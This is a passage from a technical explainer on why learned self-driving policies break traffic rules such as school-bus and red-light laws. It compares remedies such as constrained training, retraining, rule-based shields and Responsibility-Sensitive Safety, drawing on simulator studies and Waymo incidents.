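Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the budget is 1 violation per 100 school bus encounters, the policy commits 5, λ is 50 and η is 1,000. The new λ is 50 + 1,000 × 0.04 = 90, and the threshold in the bus example falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Training keeps raising λ until the policy meets the budget. If violations then fall below the budget, λ falls and the penalty for each violation shrinks. So where breaking the rule earns more reward, training also raises the violation rate to the budget when it is below it.

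The budget also doesn't determine when the car breaks the rule. Suppose ten of 1,000 encounters involve a very long wait. A policy that drives past the bus in those ten and waits in the other 990 exactly meets a budget of 1 violation per 100 encounters. It also earns more reward than a policy that spreads its ten violations evenly, because it breaks the rule where doing so saves the most time.

Since V can't be negative, setting d to zero would mean λ could only rise, and a car that is ever unsure about a bus's signals would end up stopping for almost every bus. The limit would still apply only to the average over simulated drives, so it wouldn't block a particular illegal action on the road.

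A multiplier reacts only after violations have happened, so the policy may exceed its limit for much of training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, was an early and influential method for training large networks under such limits. It makes a small change to the policy at each update, choosing the one that most improves estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within the limit. According to *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), CPO comes close to satisfying the constraint throughout training and generally enforces it better than multiplier methods do.

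Researchers have since proposed several successors. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) guides the policy towards the limit gradually so that the policy doesn't swing back and forth across it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's updates and apparently aims to control unusually bad drives too, since its name refers to an inequality about how often a quantity goes far above its average. But the large driving studies of 2025 and 2026 discussed here did not use constrained training. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that also improves a policy in small steps, and handled violations by penalizing them or ending the drive.

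### Self-play and large-scale planners

In self-play, copies of one policy control the vehicles around each other, so the simulated traffic drives better as the policy improves. Apple's policy drove 1.6 billion simulated km this way in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It earned 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reached. Each simulated driver had a random penalty between 0 and 1 for running a red light, so the penalty never exceeded the reward for one waypoint. The policy received its penalties as an input, so the researchers could change them after training. Lowering the red-light penalty made the policy more likely to run red lights.

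In Apple's best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. Only collisions and leaving the road counted as incidents, and every driver in the simulation had cautious settings. Three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator provide better evidence about traffic rules. The table compares Apple's policy with whichever of the two Tartu policies drove better, in events per kilometre.

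| Routes | Red lights, Apple | Red lights, Tartu | Stop signs, Apple | Stop signs, Tartu | Vehicle collisions, Apple | Vehicle collisions, Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | 0.01 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| LAV | 0.00 | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Longest6 | 0.04 | 2.82 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The two policies collided with other vehicles about equally often, but the Tartu policy ran far more red lights and stop signs, so learning to avoid crashes did not teach it the traffic rules.

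Apple's violation rates are low for a benchmark but would be far too high for a fleet. At 0.04 red-light violations per kilometre, cars covering Waymo's two million miles a week would run almost 130,000 red lights each week. The estimate is also rough because it represents fewer than ten violations, recorded over three runs of Longest6's 36 routes, each one or two kilometres long. Some of those violations may be errors in CARLA's scoring, to which Apple's researchers attribute 16% of all their policy's infractions.

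CaRL ends the simulated drive in CARLA when the car runs a red light or stop sign, so the car can't collect the reward for the rest of the route. If the car detects that the light is red, it gains nothing by going, however long the wait. This is more reliable than trying to set a penalty larger than the benefit of the violation. It works only in training, since a real drive continues after the car runs a light.

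Jaeger and colleagues increased CaRL's training from 10 million to 300 million samples, with larger batches, and its driving score rose from 31 to 64 out of 100. It hit 0.01 pedestrians and 0.36 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach. The published comparison doesn't list red-light violations separately. The nuPlan benchmark doesn't score red-light or stop-sign violations, and the team dropped the reward terms for both when training for it, partly because the recorded human drivers regularly appeared to break those rules. CaRL's score of about 91 on nuPlan is therefore not evidence that it obeys traffic lights.

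### Reward, scale or simplified perception?

The effect of the reward is clearest for stop signs. The Tartu policy had no penalty for running them and usually ignored them unless another vehicle was approaching. Apple's paper is inconsistent about whether its policy had such a penalty, because the main text mentions one but the detailed reward lists a penalty for red lights and not for stop signs. Xiaomi's experiment with DriveZero also suggests that the reward matters, since adding a red-light penalty roughly halved red-light violations.

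The reward doesn't fully explain the gap at red lights, because the Tartu researchers believe their penalty was very similar to Apple's. From a sample, they estimate that 84% of their policy's violations happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the line. CARLA counts these cases as violations, but their penalty did not. If the sample is typical, the cases where the car steered round the line still come to about 0.45 per kilometre on Longest6, roughly ten times Apple's total rate.

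Scale may account for some of the rest. Apple's policy trained on the equivalent of 9,500 years of driving. The Tartu policy trained on 57 years and used a network about a tenth of the size. But Apple also trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu team used a map of their city, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

More self-play also doesn't guarantee good driving around other kinds of drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-play policy in 1,000 difficult traffic situations. The policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars controlled by the same kind of policy, but 38.8 among replayed human traffic, which could not react to it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) and *SPACeR* (2025) combine self-play with human driving to make such policies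 more human-like. This could also bring back human violations, depending on whose driving they use.

Simplified perception probably contributes a great deal to the low rates. In all three projects, the CARLA tests gave the policy the positions of other vehicles and the state of each traffic light directly. In the bus example, this would make p either 0 or 1, and a modest penalty would be enough to outweigh any wait of ordinary length. A hand-written program with the same kind of privileged information ran 0.02 to 0.06 red lights per kilometre in Apple's tests, about as few as Apple's learned policy. Accurate information isn't sufficient, though, since CARLA's built-in autopilot ran between 0.28 and 3.99 per kilometre.

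Simulators leave out cameras mainly for speed. Yin et al. (2026), in *Pictura*, explain that the number of steps self-play needs determines what the policy can observe, and they built a faster way to render a driver's-eye view. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains policies to drive from images and adapts them to real cameras. The Tartu researchers want to put their policy in a real car, but say they still need to add hidden objects and detection errors to its training. To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to vary the reward, the amount of training and the perception errors one at a time and count violations of each rule.

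## Whether retraining removes a violation

When a learned policy breaks a rule, engineers usually try to keep the design and change the training. They can collect more recordings, delete those that show illegal driving, give rare ones more weight, generate scenes that nobody recorded, or train the finished policy further with a reward for obeying the rule. Each option addresses some causes of violations but not others.

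### Collecting more encounters

More recordings help a policy trained on too few examples of stopped school buses, or on examples from too few angles. Waymo tried this in Austin, where it worked with the school district to collect data on bus light patterns. It told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since its software changes.

The variety of the recordings matters more than their number. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), about seven minutes of manual driving was enough to teach a policy to follow a simulated road, though one run in ten ended in a collision. The failures occurred mostly in situations with little training data. The simulator's autopilot didn't fill these gaps, because it chose turns at random and rarely made some of them. The project switched to a program that lists every starting point on the map, works out which manoeuvres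 are possible from each, and checks each recording before accepting it.

An engineer could plan school bus data the same way. There are 72 combinations of four directions of approach, three signal states, day or night, and other cars waiting, passing or absent. A parking lot session like the one in Austin can cover many of them, but it's hard to stage other drivers passing the bus illegally.

Better coverage still doesn't correct a violation that the recorded drivers themselves commit.

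### Filtering out illegal driving

To stop a policy from copying violations, engineers can check each recorded drive against the rule's formula and delete the drives that fail. Suppose drivers illegally pass a stopped bus in 50 of 1,000 recorded drives. If the check catches 45 of these and wrongly deletes 1% of the legal drives, 5 violations remain among about 946 drives. The policy then learns a violation rate of about 0.5% instead of 5%.

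Those five are unlikely to be a random sample. If the checker uses the same perception software as the car, it will tend to miss violations where the bus's lights were hard to see, and the policy will keep learning to pass the bus in those conditions.

Filtering also removes data where it is scarcest. In the earlier example, 31 of 50 drivers passed the bus when other cars were already passing. Deleting those 31 examples leaves only 19 legal ones for the situation where they matter most. A company that trains on data from its own driverless cars has to filter that data too, or the policy will be trained to imitate the cars' violations.

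*VL-DPO* (2026) suggests that selecting good driving can have a large effect. Further training an existing motion model on only the highest-rated human path in each scene raised the model's average rating from 7.08 to 7.86. But the ratings covered driving quality in general, and a smooth, confident path round a school bus could still be illegal.

### Giving rare cases more weight

If a fraction f of the training examples show a stopped school bus and each gets weight w, their share of the training score is

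wf / (1 + (w − 1)f)

If f is one in 100,000, the highest weight that Sudhakar and colleagues allowed, 15, raises the share to only 0.015%. Raising it to 1% would take a weight of about 1,000, and the network would then train so heavily on a few hundred recordings that it might memorise them.

Giving a situation extra weight in retraining can't correct a violation the system copied from drivers. The weight multiplies the score for staying and the score for passing by the same amount, so the probability of passing that scores best is still the proportion of drivers who passed.

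Retraining can even make a violation more likely. Sudhakar and colleagues selected examples by how the car moved, such as braking hard or setting off from rest. They had a good reason to include setting off, since some policies learn to stop but not to start again. But the scheme gives extra weight to a driver who stops and then pulls out round a bus, and none to one who keeps waiting behind it. The researchers also acknowledge that a policy trained this way can't produce a behaviour missing from the recordings.

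### Generating synthetic scenes

Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, to simulate situations its cars had never directly observed. The resulting Waymo World Model generates lidar readings as well as camera images.

Synthetic scenes can make a policy drive better overall. The planner in OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* improved in closed-loop tests after further training on generated dangerous scenes, and it still did well in common situations. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* added 237,000 simulated scenes to 100,000 real ones, and its score on the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 94.8 to 95.3. Neither result isolates the effect on violations of a specific traffic rule.

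The generated details may also be wrong. *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (2025) reports that fine-tuning video generators on driving footage makes the images look better but can lose fine motion, such as pedestrians' movements. The generators may get a school bus's alternating lights wrong just as easily, and a policy could then learn to respond to a flicker that no real bus produces.

Engineers are also unlikely to generate a scene they have never imagined, such as a bus blocking a driveway. Because a generated scene has no recorded driver, they need another source for the correct action, such as a teacher program or a reward.

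### Fine-tuning with rules and preferences

In rule-based fine-tuning, the engineer puts the rule itself into the training score, which can correct a violation that the policy copied from people. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, began with a network that turns an image and text into driving commands. They trained it to imitate a hand-written driving program on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. Then, for each image, they sampled four candidate actions, projected the car's motion a short way ahead, and checked it against three rules adapted from the British Highway Code. The rules covered speed for the conditions, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Each candidate received the reward

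R = (1/n)·Σ s_k + 0.05·m/n − ‖a − a*‖²

Here n is the number of rules that apply and m is the number satisfied. The score s_k is +1 if the action satisfies rule k and −1 if the action breaks the rule. The last term is the squared distance between the candidate a and the demonstrated action a*. Training raises the probability of candidates that do better than the group's average.

The best of three training algorithms cut the violation rate on about 3,600 test images from 7.07% to 2.41%. Before fine-tuning, the policy never slowed down when it had to give way, and afterwards it always did. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads, which the demonstrations had broken, rose from 43.6% to 100%. Compliance with the following-distance rule started between 75% and 87%, depending on the conditions, and rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

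The rules are still soft penalties in this reward. When three rules apply, satisfying one more adds about 0.68 points, while using no throttle where the demonstrator used full throttle subtracts 1 point. If the demonstrator accelerated illegally, copying that action could score higher than obeying the rule.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules. When Dagda and colleagues removed the giving-way rule from the reward, giving-way violations rose from zero to 6.1%. But removing the speed rule instead raised them to 5.4%, and removing the following-distance rule raised them to 4.4%. The policy also moved much closer to the demonstrations during fine-tuning, with its average throttle error falling from 47% to 19%. A comparison with the same amount of extra imitation training and no rules would help separate the effect of the rules from that of imitation.

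The same checker supplied both the reward and the test score, so any error it made in interpreting a scene could affect both. The policy never drove a full route, so the experiment did not measure progress. The best version braked in 38.7% of straight-driving cases and accelerated in 4%, while the other two braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%.

In *ROVER* (2025), designers checked a robot policy against formal rules, including a speed limit, then changed its reward and retrained the policy. The table compares the results with those of the two red-light experiments described earlier.

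| Experiment | Starting policy | Change in training | Result | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagda and colleagues | Imitation, simulated images | Reward for three Highway Code rules | Violations fell from 7.07% to 2.41% | Progress not measured |
| Sudhakar and colleagues | Imitation, real recordings | Extra weight, plus traffic-light and stop-line labels | Planned red-light crossings fell from 7.3% to 6.8% | False stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9% |
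| *DriveZero* | Reward training from scratch | Red-light penalty | Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03% | All six driving scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points |
| *ROVER* | Reward training | Changed reward after rule checks | Compliance rose 53% on one rule and 91% on another | One rule's average violation became more severe |

Xiaomi left the red-light penalty out of the reward for its main reported policy, and the usual benchmarks would have shown little benefit from adding it. *RAF-VLA* (2026) already reports 99.8 for traffic-light compliance on NAVSIM v2 after supervised training alone.

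### Why fine-tuning stalls

A policy fine-tuned by comparing sampled actions learns a rule only when some of those actions obey it and others break it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, found difficult scenes in which every attempt by their policy scored zero. No attempt scored above the average, so training had nothing to reinforce.

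The same problem returns once the policy rarely breaks the rule. If it breaks a rule in 1% of samples, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a violation. At 0.1%, about 0.8% do. Reducing violations to the level a fleet needs therefore takes more and more samples, unless engineers seek out the scenes where the policy still fails.

Luo and colleagues discarded scenes that the policy already handled reliably, which cut the training set from 85,000 examples to 24,000. When the policy failed, a larger model diagnosed the error, the policy tried again with that advice, and they added the improved attempt to the training data. But the larger model also received the path the human had driven, so if the human broke a rule, the model's advice could steer the policy towards the same violation.

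Changing the reward may have almost no effect. *CARE-Drive* (2026) added a reward for making progress safely, and the overall score rose only from 88.738 to 88.840. Doubling the new reward's weight lowered the score to slightly below its original value. The reward can also push a policy to either extreme. In a small experiment in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), a reward that gave progress 5/12 of the weight made a cautious planner favor progress too much, while a safety-focused reward kept it overcautious. The researchers therefore trained for progress first, then fixed the safety problems.

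A policy can keep exploiting a loophole in its reward no matter how long it trains. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a policy that used one to drive round a red stop line, and suggests closing it with an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of actions instead of a numerical reward, making the better action in each pair more likely. *VL-DPO* used a vision-language model to choose the pairs, which worked better than training only on the highest-rated human paths. *TakeAD* (2025) used moments when an expert took over from the policy. Performance improved for four rounds and then levelled off, which *TakeAD* attributes partly to the base model having no traffic-light recognition. Expert corrections at red lights do not give such a model a way to tell red from green.

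When a policy goes wrong because it has drifted into unfamiliar positions, engineers can let it drive in simulation and have a teacher supply the right action wherever it ends up. *OPTED* (2026) fine-tuned two driving models this way and matched the performance of reward training with a fraction of the resources. The paper shows one of the models stopping correctly at a red light afterwards, but that illustration is its only evidence on red lights, because the measures it lists are collisions, leaving the road or route corridor, and progress.

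### When a fix breaks something else

A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so training it to improve at one can make it worse at another. Engineers call this a regression, and researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. The driving model in *MindDrive* (2025) did best after two passes of reward training, succeeding in 55.09% of tests. With more passes, its success rate fell to 45.12%.

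*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) tested for forgetting with 900,000 questions about 180,000 driving images. Retraining the whole network caused severe forgetting when the scenes differed from the training data. Freezing some layers or training only small added components preserved more knowledge but gave worse results on the driving task. Models forgot less when the same amount of training data came from several sources.

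Forgetting can also happen partway through training. Dagda and colleagues tried three algorithms. With two of them, the policy learned to give way and then repeatedly lost some of that ability, and violation rates during training were between 10% and 35%. The version an engineer saves may therefore be worse than the one before it.

An average score can hide these losses. *CARE-Drive* trains corrections to a base planner's path and counts how many scenes improved and how many got worse.

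| Measure | Scenes improved | Scenes made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 50 | 33 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 293 | 92 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 167 | 84 |

The corrected planner was better overall on all three measures, but about 40% of the scenes where its collision result changed got worse. Anyone deciding whether to release an update needs to check those 33 scenes, because the new version may break a rule in one of them that the old version obeyed.

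A regression can also occur without any forgetting. In Waymo's August 2025 release, a new prediction method triggered an old feature. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses that had their stop arms out, so Waymo discovered it from driving on public roads. "Increased rates" may also mean that its cars had passed some buses this way before the release.

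### Replaying old failures

Engineers keep a regression suite, a set of scenes that they rerun on every new release. After a violation, they add the recording to the suite and check that the updated car now behaves correctly.

Testing a retrained policy on one recording is not enough, because it can learn to handle that bus on that street and still fail at the next one. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method for turning a single failure into a family of tests. The method identifies the pattern that caused the failure, varies the rest of the scene, and checks whether any new failure has the same cause. For the recalled school bus fault, engineers could vary the bus's angle, the length of the stop and the traffic behind, while recording whether the software classifies the car as blocking the bus. If the updated car still passes the bus but no longer makes that classification error, engineers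 need to look for a different fault.

A simple replay is open-loop, and it also shows the wrong camera images once the new software takes a different path from the recorded car. AlpaSim, the simulator used for *OPTED*, avoids the image problem by reconstructing recorded scenes in 3D and rendering them from the car's new position.

Even a perfect replay tests only the scenes in the suite. Engineers can extend the suite with generated scenes, but these will still miss anything nobody thought to include. Waymo wrote in its recall report that the November school bus update went out "following successful validation", and NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had counted happened after that update. Waymo has not published the validation scenes, so it is unclear whether they omitted the situations that caused the later incidents.

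### Faults that new data cannot fix

Before retraining, an engineer should check that the fault is in a learned component. In the autumn 2025 school bus violations, retraining the prediction method might have reduced how often it wrongly predicted that the car was blocking a bus. But whenever that error still occurred, the designed feature would have sent the car past the children.

Whether retraining can correct a wrong priority, like the ranking of hazards in Waymo's construction-zone filing with NHTSA, depends on where the ranking came from. If the policy learned it, retraining with a rule-based reward might change it. More recordings of cones won't change a ranking that engineers wrote into the code.

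New driving data also can't correct a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer, as one did on East Oltorf Street, according to the NTSB. Better perception might have made the question unnecessary, but fixing the agent's mistake means changing the prompt, the staff training or the authority an answer carries. Retraining could even spread the error if a company used its agents' answers as training labels, because the network would learn from that "No" that a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms had no active signals.

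### Where retraining works better than a written rule

Retraining is often the right fix when the car has failed to recognise something. A stricter rule against entering closed ramps would have made no difference to Waymo's cars in Phoenix, which missed the ramp closure signs. A stricter rule about school buses would also make no difference when a car misses their signals from the side or in low sun.

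Retraining can also improve judgment where the law sets a standard. No statute lists the right speed for every combination of ice, traffic and visibility, but a policy can learn from many examples and apply what it learned to a combination nobody specified. Dagda and colleagues' icy-road result is limited evidence for this, because the researchers had to choose the speed thresholds themselves.

Engineers may have to retrain a driving system even when they would prefer to write a rule. One example is the Waymo that tried to pass patrol cars on Interstate 280. Engineers could write "stay behind a patrol car that is running a traffic break", but the car would first have to tell a traffic break from a patrol car changing lanes, and it would probably have to learn that from recordings.

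## Hard constraints and rule-based shields at the moment of decision

Engineers can also enforce a rule after training, each time the car decides what to do. They usually do this with a hard constraint, a condition that no chosen action may violate, whatever the gain. In the reward example, a long enough wait made it worthwhile to pass a school bus. A hard constraint rules out passing the bus, so the length of the wait no longer matters.

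A constraint can apply to the paths a planner chooses from, the action it has chosen, or where and when the car is allowed to drive.

### Discarding illegal paths

Many planners propose several paths and then pick the one with the best score. A path filter goes between these two steps:

1. The planner proposes its candidates, each with a speed at every point.
2. The software works out what each candidate would do to the facts in the rule, such as whether the car would move while a bus's signal is active.
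3. It runs the rule's formula on each candidate and discards those that fail.
4. The planner picks the best-scoring path that remains.
5. If no path remains, a fallback takes over, usually braking.

Suppose the policy scores driving round a stopped school bus at 0.7, creeping forward at 0.2 and waiting at 0.1. The filter discards the first two and the car waits, although the policy rated waiting lowest. If the policy had proposed only the first two, the filter would have left no options, so it makes sense to include a full stop in every list of candidates.

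In step 2, the software should assume that the bus's signal stays on until the car sees it go off.

According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), the strongest recent planners on the nuPlan benchmark combine learning with rule-based selection or refinement. But nuPlan gives them the true positions of everything in the scene, so their scores reflect how well the rules work with accurate information. Smirnova and colleagues warn that filtering adds computation and can fail in unfamiliar conditions, where violations are harder to detect.

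### Replacing an illegal action

A shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces an action the policy has chosen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build one with a mathematical guarantee. The designers must supply the rule as a temporal-logic formula, along with a simplified model of how the car's surroundings can respond to each action.

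1. Software combines the formula and the model into a game, in which the surroundings choose what happens next and the car chooses its response.
2. It finds the safe states, meaning those from which the car can keep obeying the rule whatever the surroundings do.
3. On the road, the shield lets the policy's action through if every outcome in the model is a safe state. Otherwise it substitutes an action that passes this test.

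Because of step 2, the shield acts well before a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Similarly, a car that must stop for a school bus can do so in time only if its speed is at most √(2ad), where d is the distance to the stopping point and a is the braking rate. At 20 metres, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 12.6 metres per second, or 28 mph.

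The shield can also go in front of the policy and offer it only the safe actions. Placing it after the policy has the advantage that it works with a finished policy, even one trained without a shield. The policy can then supply a ranked list of actions, and the shield selects the first safe one.

The shield guarantees that the car never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead to a violation. These guarantees assume that the car starts in a safe state, that the model covers everything the surroundings actually do, and that the shield's inputs are correct. If a bus can switch on its signal later than the model allows, the proof no longer applies.

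The method works only for rules whose violation happens at an identifiable moment. Both school bus formulas qualify because they use "weak until", which never requires the bus to leave. The shield also keeps track of which state the rule is in, so an officer's order to stop can remain in force when a truck hides the officer.

Engineers have to leave the shield on after training. If the shield replaces an illegal action and the policy receives the reward for the replacement, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing illegal actions. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even penalizing the proposal doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it.

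A shield that acts after all the other driving software would probably have prevented the autumn 2025 school bus violations that Waymo described in its recall. The cars had already begun to yield, and the shield would have kept them yielding no matter which part of the software proposed moving off.

### Keeping the car out of the situation

Operating limits apply to the whole trip rather than to individual manoeuvres. The company lists the roads, hours and weather its system handles badly. Before and during each trip, software checks the route against this list using the map, the time and the weather forecast, and refuses or reroutes the trip if it would break a limit. If conditions go outside the limits on the way, the car has to leave the affected area or find somewhere safe to stop.

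When Austin's school district told Waymo to keep its cars off the streets around school hours, it was asking for an operating limit. The cars would have lost 8 hours and 10 minutes of service, about a third of the day. But because the limit relies on a clock, which is much more reliable than a detector of flashing lights, they would have avoided most school buses without having to recognise them.

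A limit reduces the number of encounters but not the violation rate in those that remain. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and passes 0.5% of them, or ten. If new limits remove 90% of the encounters, the fleet will pass about one bus a week, but the software will be no better at stopping for buses.

As with Waymo's flood restrictions, limits also work only for situations somebody can anticipate.

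### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of hard constraints for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses its five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

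For the first rule, RSS defines a safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. The rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car brakes hard and the rear car is accelerating when this happens. The minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max.

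Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the model prevents collisions in the direction of travel.

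The proof depends on the assumed braking values. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres and may crash if it has left only 40.4. If designers assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would be 65.4 metres, as if all the traffic ahead were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the values determine how much bad driving by others a car has to allow for.

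Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formalises the duty of care, which is a legal standard rather than a bright-line rule. It mainly concerns avoiding collisions and responsibility for them, and it isn't a traffic code. A car following RSS could pass a stopped school bus while keeping a safe distance from everyone, and the RSS rule about limited visibility might only make it slow down in case a child stepped out. To obey the school bus law, the car needs that law as a separate constraint.

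RSS also assumes the measured positions and speeds are correct. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that RSS, shields and similar checks work on physical quantities and are not designed to catch a model that misreads a direction or hallucinates part of the scene.

### What the companies say they have installed

Mobileye still builds on RSS. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says RSS encodes safety principles that "don't need to be learned". Mobileye (2026) wrote in September that RSS helps keep a vehicle's decisions within "verifiable safety boundaries". According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, the company has a separate remedy for each of four types of error, and uses RSS for planning errors, which include misreading what other road users intend to do.

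NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. A SelfDrivingCars360 description of NVIDIA's software calls the guardrails "deterministic, rule-based functions". The functions it names, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning, are meant to prevent collisions and drifting, not to make the car obey traffic signals.

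Waymo said in an August 2026 post that its onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a "hard backstop". But the layer relies on AI techniques such as reinforcement learning. If a learned model decides whether a path is legal, the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't cover that decision, and the layer may make mistakes.

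The layer may also share mistakes with the planner. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that the decoder generating the car's trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo calls the layer separate and independent, but it could still depend on the same perception as the planner. The posts don't list the laws the layer checks or describe what the car does when the layer rejects a path.

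Waymo's cars broke traffic rules in 2026, after the company had described this layer. There are several possible reasons:

- The layer had no rule for the situation.
- It had the rule but received a wrong fact. This fits the missed ramp closure signs in Phoenix and possibly the remote agent's wrong answer on East Oltorf Street.
- It had the right facts but misjudged the path.
- It let the path through because the alternatives looked more dangerous, as may have happened in the Bay Area construction zones.

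An outsider can't choose between these without the layer's records. The violations don't show that the layer is useless, because the public doesn't see the illegal paths it blocked. But they do show that a car with a "hard backstop" won't necessarily obey a particular rule.

### What shields gain and cost in simulation

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks the final steering, throttle and brake commands of TFv6, a finished driving model. The guard has five rules, which cover obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks any of them, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all five.

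They tested it in the CARLA simulator on pairs of routes with the same hazard, one with familiar objects and one with unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar routes, collisions fell in every category and the share of routes completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. On the familiar routes, that share fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The researchers treat this drop as a measure of unnecessary interventions, so it is the closest figure here to a count of false stops. On another benchmark that the model already handled well, the drop was larger, from 99.0% to 94.8%.

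When the network is unsure about the light, this guard's red-light rule limits the car's speed by degrees instead of requiring a stop. That avoids sudden braking for a false alarm, but it brings back a trade-off between caution and progress in the cases where a hard rule would matter most.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracted rules from recorded driving, including one for stopping at red lights, and used them to shield a vision-language model that drove by choosing to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The shield predicted the next few steps for each choice and overrode the model 7,784 times. Red-light violations fell from 13 to 3 and collisions from 14 to 4, but completed routes also fell, from 32 to 30.

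This shield overrides a violation only when a pedestrian or vehicle is close, so it may let the car run a red light at an empty junction, much as Tesla's rolling-stop function did at stop signs. That could explain some of the three remaining violations. An engineer who wants the car to obey the law would have to remove this condition. Red-light violations ranged from 3 to 7 across different weightings of the model's own preference, with no steady trend, so small differences between these settings mean little.

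Frequent overrides can also put a policy in situations it has not learned to handle. Nukapotula and colleagues found this with a policy that steered a robot through buildings, where the strictest shield lowered its success rate by 4.3 percentage points. They reduced the loss by overriding the policy only when the safety benefit was large enough, which is reasonable for keeping a comfortable distance from people but not for a red light.

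*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a path filter on the learned planner SparseDriveV2. The filter used a separate detector and rejected paths that scored badly on collisions, staying on the road and similar measures. It cut collisions by almost four-fifths, but the success rate also fell because rejecting a path does not produce a better one. In the same study, braking whenever the RSS distance was unsafe lowered the success rate by about 8 points.

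| Added to the learned planner | Effect on safety | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, unfamiliar routes | Routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0% | Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0% |
| Shield by Nukapotula and colleagues | Red-light violations fell from 13 to 3 | Average route completion fell from 69.2% to 67.2% |
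| Path filter alone in *AutoAgent0* | Collisions per route fell from 0.445 to 0.095 | Success fell from 63.4% to 60.0% |
| RSS braking alone in *AutoAgent0* | Driving score, which includes violations, rose from 66.7 to 69.5 | Success fell from 63.8% to 55.6% |

A safety layer can delay the car at times and still help it complete more of its route. *CoSafe* (2026) reports 87.8% fewer safety violations across several planners and an average increase of 16% in route completion. This is probably because the unprotected planners crashed so often that avoiding crashes let them get further. The better the original planner, the less this benefit offsets the delays.

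Most of these results concern collisions. Only the red-light count by Nukapotula and colleagues is direct evidence about a bright-line rule, and it covers a small number of violations in a simulator.

### When the policy and the shield share a detector

A shield acts on what the car perceives. Suppose the detector misses the signals on 2% of stopped school buses, and the policy passes all of those buses. If the shield relies on the same detector, it blocks none of these violations, and the car still passes 40 buses in 2,000 encounters.

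If the shield has its own detector, which also misses 2% of bus signals but fails independently, both detectors miss the signals in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of encounters, or one in 2,500.

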